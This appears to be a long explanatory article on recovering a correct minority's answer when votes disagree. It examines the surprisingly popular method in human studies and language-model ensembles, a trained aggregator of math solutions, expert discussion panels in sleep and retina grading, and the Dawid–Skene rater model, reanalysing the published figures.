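Honesty is also the best strategy only if others are honest. If everyone agreed to swap "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, nobody would gain by being the only one to tell the truth.

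Money may not deter people from cheating if they care more about the outcome than about their pay. Schoenebeck and Tao designed a voting system without payments for this case. They replace the average prediction with the median, which a few extreme predictions can't move far. In the Philadelphia example, cheats who predicted 0% would have to make up more than half of all respondents to change the result.

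Schoenebeck and Tao also let voters say that they want one outcome whatever the facts are. The organiser automatically records the most helpful prediction for that voter's side, so the voter gains nothing by pretending to be undecided. If more than half of the voters are committed to one side, that side wins. Otherwise, the organiser compares the recorded votes with the median prediction. The system is designed to find the outcome that most voters would want if they knew the facts, and honesty is close to optimal even for groups that coordinate. But everyone has to know roughly how many voters are committed to each side, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no system can give such strong guarantees without such knowledge.

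## How well does the surprisingly popular method work with people and with language models?

The proofs about the surprisingly popular answer assume an unlimited number of ideal reasoners. Prelec and colleagues also tested the method on real groups of 20 to 51 people, and it made fewer mistakes than a majority vote. Other researchers have since adapted it to language models, where it has often made more mistakes than a vote. Much of the difference seems to be due to where the predictions come from.

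### Capitals, trivia, art and skin lesions

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies. In three of them, 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 members of the MIT community judged 50 statements, one for each US state, that named the state's largest city as its capital, such as "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama". Another 39 people, recruited online, judged 80 trivia statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged 80 skin lesions, and 20 art professionals and 20 students with no art training judged the prices of the same 90 artworks. Everyone also predicted how the others would vote.

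Across all 490 items in the studies, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on the state capitals and 14% fewer on the trivia. By the researchers' test, the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the items are not fully independent. The capitals are counted three times and the artworks twice, so there were only 300 different questions.

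The capitals also suited the method unusually well, because in most states, as in Pennsylvania, the largest city is a tempting wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues chose the trivia questions from pilot tests so that the majority would be wrong on about half, which left the method many mistakes to correct. In the pilots, only 30% of people knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. Yet the method corrected few of the majority's mistakes. The published P value for the trivia, 0.031, is consistent with the two methods disagreeing on just six questions and the surprisingly popular answer being right on all six.

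The predictions help to explain why. Let a be the average share of votes that an answer's supporters predict for it, and b the average share that its opponents predict. The answer is surprisingly popular if its actual share of the votes is greater than

b / (1 − a + b).

The table applies this formula to the average predictions in each study.

| Study | Answer | Supporters' prediction (a) | Opponents' prediction (b) | Votes needed to win |
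|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | "True" | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | "True" | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | "Malignant" | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students | Above $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | Above $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

These thresholds are rough, because people's predictions varied from question to question. For trivia, the threshold was 52%, so the method was almost the same as a majority vote. For the capitals, "true" needed about 64% of the votes, so the method usually rejected a wrong city that had only a narrow majority. More than half of the individual trivia predictions were within ten percentage points of an even split, compared with about a third for the capitals. The online participants may have put little effort into predicting, or they may have had no idea what other people knew.

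Art prices show best how the predictions correct for a shared belief. Voters believed that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that belief once per voter. The professionals expected few votes for high prices, so five votes out of 20 were typically enough to make "above $30,000" surprisingly popular. With this lower threshold, the group's answers no longer leaned towards either price range, and the method told expensive works from cheap ones about as well as the best individuals in each group. But the method couldn't supply knowledge that the group lacked. Fourteen of the 20 professionals showed a statistically clear ability to tell expensive works from cheap ones, compared with only five of the 20 students.

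The dermatologists' study is the closest to medical labelling. The dermatologists had an average of 10.5 years' experience, and biopsies had established which lesions were cancerous. Twelve of them saw 40 benign and 20 malignant lesions, and the other 13 saw 20 benign and 40 malignant ones, so half of the 80 images must have appeared in both surveys. They diagnosed each lesion, rated their confidence on a six-point scale and estimated on an eleven-point scale how other dermatologists would split. Prelec and colleagues published each method's accuracy only in charts, where the surprisingly popular method scored highest on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance. Kappa gives missed cancers and false alarms equal weight, which a clinic wouldn't. The method typically needed 62% of the votes to be for "malignant" before it chose that label, so it probably gained more by correcting the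 majority's false alarms than by finding cancers the majority had missed.

Their article also reports that the method made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote on the 290 items with confidence ratings. McCoy, one of the three researchers, gives 30.8% and 210 items in his thesis. The count of 210 must be right, because the studies that asked about confidence had 50, 80 and 80 questions. By the thesis's figures, the method made 21.1% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence, and weighted votes made about 12% fewer errors than a majority vote. The article's figures imply 15% for this last comparison.

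### Forecasts and the problem of small studies

Somebody could have known the answers to all of these questions. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) instead applied the method to events that hadn't happened yet, using predictions collected every week during the 2017–2018 American football season. It covered all 256 regular-season games.

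In *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected a coding error that had put the wrong predictions and confidence ratings into some analyses of participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about football. The original accuracy figures for the surprisingly popular and confidence-weighted methods are therefore unreliable for that group, which is where one would most hope to find a correct minority.

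Football is a hard test for any such method because a team with a 60% chance of winning still loses four times in ten. Two sensible methods will also pick the same winner in most games. If they differed on 30 of the 256 games, one method would have to be right in at least 21 of those 30 for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

A study that finds no significant difference between the surprisingly popular method and majority voting is weak evidence against the method. Prelec and colleagues simulated groups of ideal reasoners, who were right 75% of the time on their own and 86% of the time by majority vote. In large groups, the surprisingly popular answer was almost always right. But in 1,000 simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 people each, the method did significantly better than voting in only 392, and significantly worse in none. This variation between small studies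 is also a reason not to make too much of any single success, especially one with a few dozen participants.

*Beyond Majority Voting*, the paper on combining language models' answers, cites Palley and Soll (2019) and Hosseini and colleagues (2021), two later studies of people, for cases where the majority was wrong and the surprisingly popular answer was right.

### When the method fails with people

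A correct minority's answer can win only if the group predicts fewer votes for it than it gets, and experts don't always expect to be outnumbered. In the study of dermatologists, those who called a lesion malignant predicted on average that 79% of their colleagues would agree. The dermatologists' predictions closely followed their own opinions. The more likely they thought cancer was, the more "malignant" votes they predicted, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for the state capitals.

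Suppose 40% of dermatologists correctly call a lesion malignant, and each dermatologist makes the average prediction for their side. The group as a whole then predicts, on average, that 52% will say "malignant". Only 40% do, so the method picks the wrong answer. It would pick the minority's answer only if the minority expected fewer than 49% of their colleagues to agree with them. On a difficult image, they might well expect less agreement than usual.

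Prelec and colleagues suggest asking people explicitly whether they might be in the minority and what others might think, and paying them for accurate predictions. They also wonder whether not asking about confidence first would keep people from confusing "I'm sure" with "most people will agree". These are all ideas for future testing.

The method fails in the opposite direction when a group wrongly believes it has inside knowledge, like the radiologists whose new course taught them to mistake a harmless line for a fracture. Football fans who have read a false rumour about an injured quarterback could also make the wrong team surprisingly popular. The votes and predictions would be the same if the rumour were true, so the method can detect that a group has information others lack, but not whether that information is correct.

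Most medical reference standards use very small panels, which limits the method. With three raters, the predictions can only determine whether an answer such as "malignant" needs one, two or three votes. By the averages in the table, the method would give three dermatologists the same label as a majority vote, but it would accept "expensive" if just one of three art professionals voted for it. Duggan and colleagues found that accepting a single positive reading worked well for fractures and badly for nodules. A team that already knows this can choose the rule for each finding without asking for predictions.

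Small panels also give each person's prediction too much influence. If two of three dermatologists say "malignant" and all three make the average prediction for their side, the group's average prediction is that 64% will say "malignant". The actual share is 67%, which is higher than predicted, so "malignant" wins. But if one dermatologist predicts ten points more, the average rises above 67% and the label changes to "benign". The smallest panels that Prelec and colleagues simulated had six members, all ideal reasoners. The method did well with those panels, though not perfectly.

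### Estimating predictions for language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* uses statistics to predict each model's answers, rather than asking another model to predict them. The researchers give several models the same large set of questions and record how often one model picks an option when another does. This requires many questions but no answer key. Suppose model B picks the first option on 1,000 questions, and model A picks it on 700 of those. Whenever B picks the first option, the method then predicts a 70% chance that A will pick it too.

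The researchers first shuffle the options so that the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position. To prove that a majority vote gives the correct answer a larger lead on average, they assume that each model does at least as well as guessing, that the order of the options doesn't affect its choice, and that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

A simple case from the paper shows why. Two of four models are always right, and the other two guess between two options. Both guessers are wrong on a quarter of the questions, which splits the vote 2–2. The statistics predict that the two perfect models will agree, because they always do. The guessers agree only by chance, so their wrong answer is more surprising, and the method picks it.

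The researchers therefore invert the method by using the predictions each model would have made if it had given a different answer. If B picks the first option, they look up how often A picks it when B doesn't. Good models rarely pick an option that another good model has rejected, so this number is low and their shared answer now looks surprisingly popular. In the example, the inverted method is always right.

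With two options, the paper's formulas reduce to a weighted vote. If xⱼ is the accuracy of model j, its vote has the weight

1 ± (2xⱼ − 1) × (the average of 2xᵢ − 1 over the other models),

with a minus sign for the original method and a plus sign for the inverted one. So the original method gives *less* weight to better models. If all models are equally good, both versions are identical to a majority vote.

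In a simulation, four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time answered 10,000 questions with two options each. A majority vote was right on 85.1% of the questions, the surprisingly popular method on 79.9% and the inverted method on 90.5%. The difference comes entirely from ties, because all three methods pick the majority's answer when three or four models agree. The models split 2–2 on about 21% of questions. A majority vote then picks at random and is right about half the time. The original method is right on about 26% of these ties and the inverted method on about 74%.

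This makes the inverted method less relevant to correct minorities than its name suggests. With four models and two options, it can never choose a lone dissenter's answer, because one vote can't weigh more than 2 and the other three weigh at least 1 each. In a larger group it could choose a minority's answer. For example, four perfect models would outvote five that guess.

### Results on real questions

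The next table adds the paper's results on real data for the strongest of the models it tested. These were GPT-4o and three smaller open models, all far behind today's best. The UltraFeedback task is to choose the better of two responses, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the preference recorded in the dataset. MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions. The third task is to predict whether a mother enrolled in an Indian health programme will listen to its next phone message.

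| Test | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Inverted | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two options | 85.1% | 79.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Simulation, ten options | 95.5% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 90.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Health messages | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

On real data, the inverted method gained only about half a point to one point over a majority vote. The gains were often larger with weaker models. The inverted method beat the vote in 46 of 48 tests, which covered 16 combinations of four models on each of the three tasks.

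The original method did worse than the vote with all 16 combinations on MMLU, by up to about four points. But on UltraFeedback it did better with 15 of the 16, contrary to the order the theorem suggests. One possible reason is that the weaker models did not satisfy the assumption about the order of the options. On the health task, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time and a small Qwen model only 21% of the time, and the researchers saw similar biases in the other two datasets. If several models favour the first option whatever it contains, the method predicts those votes and discounts them, much as it discounted the shared belief that art is cheap.

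*Beyond Majority Voting* argues instead that the original method did poorly because language models are more capable than human crowds and so have less of the shared bias that the method corrects. I doubt that this is the main reason, because models also share many mistakes. The statistics record only how often two models agree across thousands of questions, so the prediction is the same for a trick question as for an easy one. They give no sign that a particular question will mislead people, as the "no" voters on Philadelphia could.

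The researchers also tested the methods on the 13,886 MMLU questions for which at least two of the four strong models had picked the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of these and the inverted method on 18.7%. A third method did best, with 24.8%. It estimates each model's accuracy x from how often the models agree, and then weights its vote by

log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)],

where K is the number of options. If the accuracies are known and the errors are independent, no other rule does better on average. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, so a strong model can overrule two weak ones.

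The weighting raised accuracy on these questions from 17.2% to 24.8%, but guessing would get 25%. The researchers used the answer key to pick questions where the right answer had at most two of the four votes, so a majority vote could do no better than tie. In practice, nobody would know which questions belong in this group. On all MMLU questions, the weighting was right 90.4% of the time, only about one point more than a majority vote and less than the best single model.

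### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" almost everything but that majority voting fails to recover that knowledge.

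The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and at least one model had the right answer on 43 of them. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatically 100%. But it suggests that wrong models often make the same mistake, and adding more votes doesn't help when they do.

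The 98.4% is much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The models clearly weren't guessing on most questions, but on the hardest ones a lone correct answer may be luck. Manrique and colleagues list five questions that only one model got right, and on three of them it would be a mistake to credit that model with special insight. One refers to a document that the models never received, another refers to a court ruling that the researchers believe came too late for the models' training data, and the third has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

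Manrique and colleagues also say that majority voting "does not help", which is true compared with the best model. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. The researchers needed their answer key to identify it. A user could narrow the choice by checking a modest number of answers by hand, although the second, third and fourth models were too close to rank even with all 305 questions.

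The paper also claims that no rule can recover the right answers without an answer key, but its comparison tests only a simple majority vote. Weighting the models by estimated accuracy might do better, since four of the 15 were clearly stronger. It would probably still fail on questions that mislead the strong models too.

### Training a model to judge solutions

Votes and predictions leave out the reasons behind an answer. To use those reasons, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, had a small language model solve each mathematics problem eight times. A second model, the aggregator, then read all eight solutions and wrote a final one. They told the aggregator that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and that it could pick one, repair one or combine several.

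Without training, a model of this size didn't reliably beat a majority vote, so Zhao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems with known answers, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. The table gives the results for two years of two American contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

| Contest | Majority vote | Untrained aggregator | Trained aggregator | At least one of eight right |
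|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

The trained aggregator beat majority voting in all four contests. Most of its advantage came from problems on which the most common answer had few of the eight votes. When nearly all the solutions agreed, it did about as well as the vote. It also beat the vote when the solutions came from a stronger model than the one that produced its training examples. The improvement was about 1 point on each AIME and 8 and 4 points on the two HMMT contests.

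In one problem about making change with coins, only one of the eight solutions was correct. The aggregator compared the counts, checked the reasoning behind them and chose the right answer, 610. In another problem, all eight solutions were wrong, and the aggregator worked out the correct answer, 510, itself. Some of its gains therefore come from solving the problem anew rather than from recognising a correct minority.

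The aggregator's training also shows why a method shouldn't simply favour dissenters. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight solutions "hard" if the most common answer was wrong and "easy" if it was right. When they trained the aggregator only on hard sets, it scored 64.2% on AIME 2024, below the majority vote's 67.9%. It did best when trained on a mixture with up to one easy set for every two hard ones. When they included all the easy sets, so that the majority was right in most examples, the aggregator lost most of its advantage.

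Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the gains are roughly one or two problems per contest. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 different sets of solutions for each problem, which makes the results less dependent on lucky samples but doesn't add new problems. They also compared the aggregator with reward models, which score each solution separately. Picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than the majority vote in most comparisons, even when the reward model was about 40 times the size of the aggregator.

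The aggregator doesn't need an answer key to judge new solutions, but it needed one for training. In mathematics, researchers can find tens of thousands of problems whose answers a program can check. Radiologists would have to collect images paired with biopsy results or later scans, and there is no outside evidence for the questions of relevance that senior lawyers decide.

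## Can discussion or statistics rescue a correct dissenter?

A panel without an answer key can let its members argue, or it can use their records on other items to decide whom to believe.

### When one person persuades a group

A lone correct person is most likely to persuade a group when the others can check her answer once she has explained it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Anyone can check both answers by adding up the prices, since a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together, while a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20.

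In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students this problem and two similar ones. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with nothing to show how confident that person had been. In 40 cases a student with the wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and in 18 of those the student switched. In 35 cases a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched.

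Their next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 switched after reading the argument, and 62 of those could then explain it themselves. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%). Trouche and colleagues also changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one person in 26 accepted it.

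They then had 22 groups of students discuss the original puzzle. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer, although the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. In five groups, one student persuaded colleagues who had all agreed on a different answer. Trouche and colleagues left out another group, which had a correct member but argued that a widower may be neither "married" nor "not married".

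These conditions were favourable because Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments should matter most, and counted people as correct only if they could explain their answer. Someone who guesses correctly has no argument to offer. They cite an older study, by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted that partner's answer. They also cite research which found that people who alone have the right answer may keep quiet if they are unsure of it.

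Reasons persuade people more than the sight of a different answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers. This fits the chest X-ray panels, where pointing helped with fractures but not much with haze.

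### When bad arguments also persuade

In many labelling tasks, raters can't check an answer as easily as they can check the price of a ball. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were complicated. For example, holding national office counted as living in the country, but working somewhere didn't count as living there.

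In a study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Another group also wrote down their reasons, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their minds. Their final answers were right 71% of the time. They had already reached 66% before reading the opposing arguments, so having to write reasons may account for more than half of the improvement. The researchers couldn't rule out that the longer task had kept a different set of workers. They had also taken the opposing arguments from workers known to be accurate, which a team without an answer key couldn't do.

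In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Better-written arguments didn't solve this. When the researchers wrote the opposing arguments themselves, workers changed 46% of their answers instead of 20%, but about the same share of the changes were corrections.

Drapeau and colleagues then kept only workers whose written justifications on test questions were relatively complex according to a readability formula. With these workers, the complete system labelled 84% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote that cost the same labelled 58% correctly. However, the experiment used only 20 sentences, all positive examples, so a worker who always said yes would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the arguments made workers more accurate or just more willing to say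 yes.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single printed argument with a live discussion in which workers could reply to each other. The paper reports that this raised individual accuracy on the same kind of task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems. On a task based on the word game Codenames, which has many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

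### What sleep technologists could and couldn't settle

The largest of these studies of experts concerns sleep. Technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and label each one as waking, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 technologists label 12 recordings, three to a recording. They disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). Each technologist then reviewed the disputed windows once, citing a rule from the official guidelines for every decision. This left 1,667 disputes (37%) unresolved.

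The study compared disputes that ended in agreement with those that didn't. The table converts some of its results into odds. A number above 1 means a dispute was more likely to stay unresolved, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Odds of staying unresolved |
|---|---|
| Only some members had five years' experience | × 1.8 |
| Members used different signal filters | × 2.3 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease rather than being healthy | × 2.5 |
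| Only some members held the main professional certificate | × 0.4 |
| Only some members cited slow brain waves | × 167 |
| Only some members cited a major body movement | × 0.06 |

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disagreements about particular features of the signal best explain why disputes persist. That is plausible, but the figure of 167 exaggerates the effect. Slow waves define the deepest stage of sleep, so technologists who chose that stage had to cite them, and those who chose a lighter stage usually didn't. Technologists who never agreed on the stage were therefore almost certain to cite different features.

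Nobody had outside evidence of the true sleep stage, and some windows may contain a gradual change that fits no single label. The discussions changed the share of the night labelled as REM sleep by between −7.5% and +1.4%, with a significant fall on average. Doctors use that share when they assess several neurological diseases.

Schaekermann and colleagues didn't report how often these panels abandoned the majority's first label. In a smaller study, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues' *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, three technologists met to discuss 30 disputed windows and reached unanimous decisions on all of them. Agreement between those decisions and the initial majority was only 0.54 by Cohen's kappa. The paper gives no count, but if chance agreement was 20% to 35%, the final label differed from the majority's on roughly 9 to 11 windows.

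One of the three technologists prevailed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.02 between that technologist's first labels and the final ones, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two. Yet across all 1,920 windows, this technologist had matched the majority about as well as the others, so an agreement score would not have revealed the difference. The difference might reflect worse judgement on hard cases or less influence in the discussion.

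### How to keep a discussion fair

Before the large sleep study, its organisers watched three technologists settle disputes face to face. The group sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, and jokes about a colleague's grading style distracted from the case. A video call had similar problems, since experience and skill at arguing still influenced the group.

The organisers therefore hid the technologists' names and backgrounds, and had them write their reasons instead of speaking. People also took turns reviewing the cases, mainly because meetings were too hard to schedule. When a trial run showed that some were changing labels without reading their colleagues' comments, the organisers made the comments open automatically.

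Citing official rules may not have been essential. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot with 18 technologists in which three panels commented freely and three had to cite rules. Agreement rose from about 66% to 83% with free comments and from about 63% to 86% with cited rules. The comparison is rough because the patients in the free-comment group were healthy, while those in the cited-rules group all had Parkinson's disease.

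Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure on a dissenter who can see that she is outvoted, and the large sleep study displayed the number of votes for each label. The order of reviews also mattered. Technologists gave no reasons until their own turn, so a dissenter who went last couldn't persuade her two colleagues, who had already finished. Duggan and colleagues reduced this problem in their chest X-ray study by randomizing the order in each round. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, gave three retina specialists up to five turns each on 170 disputed images. That leaves time for colleagues to act on a useful argument, such as the advice to switch on a dark-red filter that makes new blood vessels visible.

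A rule that requires unanimity also favours the majority. In a 2–1 split, the dispute ends as soon as the dissenter gives in, but she has to convert both colleagues to win. Suppose she is right and never gives in, and each colleague independently has a 45% chance of switching, the rate in Trouche and colleagues' first experiment. She would convert both about 20% of the time and at least one about 70% of the time. Taking another majority vote on any disagreements that remain after discussion, as Duggan and colleagues did, therefore gives her a much better chance, because she needs only one colleague to switch, but it gives a persuasive dissenter who is wrong the same advantage.

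Discussions can also help people who didn't take part. Ten eye-care professionals with less specialised training reviewed their own mistakes on difficult images, and some of them also read the three specialists' written discussions. Schaekermann and colleagues found that those who read the discussions understood the correct diagnoses better, and improved more on new images for one of four eye conditions.

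### Learning whom to trust from other items

Statistical methods don't ask raters to explain anything. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is and uses this to weigh her answers. It describes a rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. For example:

| True label | She answers "fracture" | She answers "no fracture" |
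|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 60% | 40% |
| No fracture | 1% | 99% |

This radiologist misses many fractures but hardly ever reports one that isn't there, so her "fracture" is much stronger evidence than her "no fracture". Suppose three such radiologists read an X-ray independently and 10% of X-rays show a fracture. If only one radiologist reports a fracture, there is still a 52% chance that the X-ray shows one. The method can therefore produce the one-reader rule that worked for fractures in the chest X-ray study.

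Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method estimates the labels and the matrices in turn:

1. Give every item the majority's label.
2. Treat these labels as true, and work out each rater's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of every possible label for every item, using the formula below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

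The probability that an item's true label is a is proportional to

p(a) × P₁(r₁|a) × P₂(r₂|a) × …

Here p(a) is how common label a is, r₁ is the first rater's answer, and P₁(r₁|a) is the probability that she gives this answer when the true label is a, taken from her confusion matrix. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true label.

The earlier panel has a specialist who is right 95% of the time and two generalists who are each right 70% of the time. Suppose they read 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture, and each reader is equally accurate on X-rays with and without one. On average, the generalists outvote the specialist on 110 X-rays, and the specialist is right about 86 of them. Without this information, the method starts from the majority's labels, which match 89% of the specialist's answers and 79% of each generalist's.

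With those figures, the first recalculation gives the specialist a 36% chance of being right when she is outvoted. The majority still wins, but the method no longer treats those 110 labels as certain, so its estimate of the generalists' accuracy falls to 75%. The specialist's chance rises to 46% in the next round, to just over 50% in the one after that, and eventually to 78%, where it settles. The estimated accuracies settle at their true values, 95% for the specialist and 70% for the generalists. The final labels are 95% correct, compared with 89% for a majority vote, although the method wrongly overturns the majority on about 24 X-rays.

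The specialist's record on the other X-rays makes this possible. She agrees with each generalist on 68% of all X-rays, while the generalists agree with each other on only 58%. If the errors are independent, the best explanation is that she is more accurate than they are.

### When the statistics blame the wrong person

The same reasoning fails if two raters share an error. Suppose three radiologists read 100 X-rays. All three correctly label the 40 that show no fracture and the 40 that show an obvious one. The other 20 show a faint crack, which one radiologist recognises and the other two have learned to dismiss as a blood vessel.

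The majority labels 40 X-rays "fracture" and 60 "no fracture". By these labels, the two mistaken radiologists make no errors, and the correct one raises a false alarm on 20 of the 60 patients labeled healthy. The method therefore estimates that her colleagues never miss a fracture, and its next step gives the faint cracks a 0% probability of being fractures. Further steps don't change these estimates, so the correct radiologist ends up rated the least accurate on the panel.

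Drapeau and colleagues attribute such failures to the procedure getting stuck on a poor solution near its starting point. A better search wouldn't help in this example. If errors were independent, the true explanation would require two radiologists to miss the same 20 fractures by coincidence, while the false one would require only one radiologist to make mistakes. The observed answers would then be about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as probable under the false explanation as under the true one.

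Even outside evidence may be slow to correct the model. Suppose the team confirms some of the 20 fractures with CT scans, fixes those labels and runs the method again. The team would have to confirm 12 before the method labeled the other eight as fractures. A manager who saw the first few scans would probably distrust the two colleagues much sooner.

Experts sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. In Freeman, Hammel and colleagues' *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), the manager of a pathology project recalls that half of the experts interpreted a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the data useless. A model of rater skill could easily give one half of the experts low scores, but a short discussion would have exposed the misunderstanding.

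The method also needs many items per rater. It must estimate two error rates for each rater when there are two possible labels, and 20 when there are five sleep stages. Some stages are rare, so a technologist's error rates on them may be estimated from only a few windows.

### Training a model on each rater

Training an AI model on majority votes discards information, because a 2–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous panel. In *Who Said What* (2018), a study of retinal photographs, Guan and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model to imitate each doctor's grading and then combining the models' predictions. According to Schaekermann and colleagues' summary, the combination could outperform a single model trained on majority labels when both were compared with grades that specialists had agreed on after discussion.

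A model of one doctor can predict how she would grade images she has never seen. If she reliably spots faint lesions, her model may learn to detect them too, even though her colleagues outvoted her on every example. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give her model. If the weights depend on agreement with the other doctors, a shared error can distort them, as it does in the Dawid–Skene method. Weights based on biopsies or other checked cases avoid this problem but require evidence beyond the doctors' grades.

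Researchers have since applied related ideas to sleep. Nasiri (2023), in a commentary on a new training method by Fiorillo and colleagues, noted that most earlier attempts to use several experts' labels had taken a majority vote. *Modeling the Impact of Inter Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics* (2023) presents a model that predicts the majority's labels and also reproduces how experts' estimates for a whole night differ. A doctor can use the model to see that experts would disagree about a patient, but not to tell which expert is right.

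Researchers still use majority votes as reference standards. Hardarson (2026) evaluated a program for labelling sleep stages against the majority vote of ten people on 50 recordings. The program follows the written scoring rules and gives a plain-language reason for each label, so a technologist could check its reasoning when it disagrees with the majority. Every such disagreement still counts as an error in the program's score. Estimating reliability from agreement has also spread to language models, as in the weighted votes of *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025).

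### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | A correct dissenter can win if | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Experts' time | Her colleagues can check her reasons | A bad argument persuades people, or she gives in |
| Dawid–Skene | Many items per rater, with several raters on each item | Her record on other items is better | Her colleagues share an error |
| A model of each rater | Many items per rater, and a way to weight the models | Her model gets enough weight | The weights come from agreement with colleagues who are wrong |
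| Surprisingly popular answer | One extra question, and preferably a large panel | Her answer gets more votes than the group predicted | A minority shares a false belief that others don't know about |

Discussion is the most expensive method. Each technologist in the sleep study received $112.50 for about three hours of labelling and review, and one night's recording took roughly nine hours of expert time in total. The Dawid–Skene method costs almost nothing if several people have already labelled the same items.

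A team can combine the methods. The complete MicroTalk system let workers argue first and then applied a statistical model to their revised answers. If a team instead runs the model first and, to save time, discusses only the items with uncertain labels, it can miss errors. In the example with the faint cracks, the model assigns complete certainty to all 20 wrong labels, so the panel would never discuss them. It is safer to discuss at least a random sample of all the items with a dissenter, including those on which the model assigns complete certainty to the label she rejects.

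## When a model contradicts its human raters, who is right?

When raters disagree, a labelling team might settle little by asking an AI model to break the tie. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022), three Polish retina specialists and IDx-DR, a screening device with US regulatory approval, graded photographs from 335 diabetic patients. The researchers then converted every grade to a yes-or-no judgement of whether the patient needed a referral. The specialists were unanimous on 309 patients and split two to one on 26. The device matched the majority in 12 of those splits and the lone specialist in 14.

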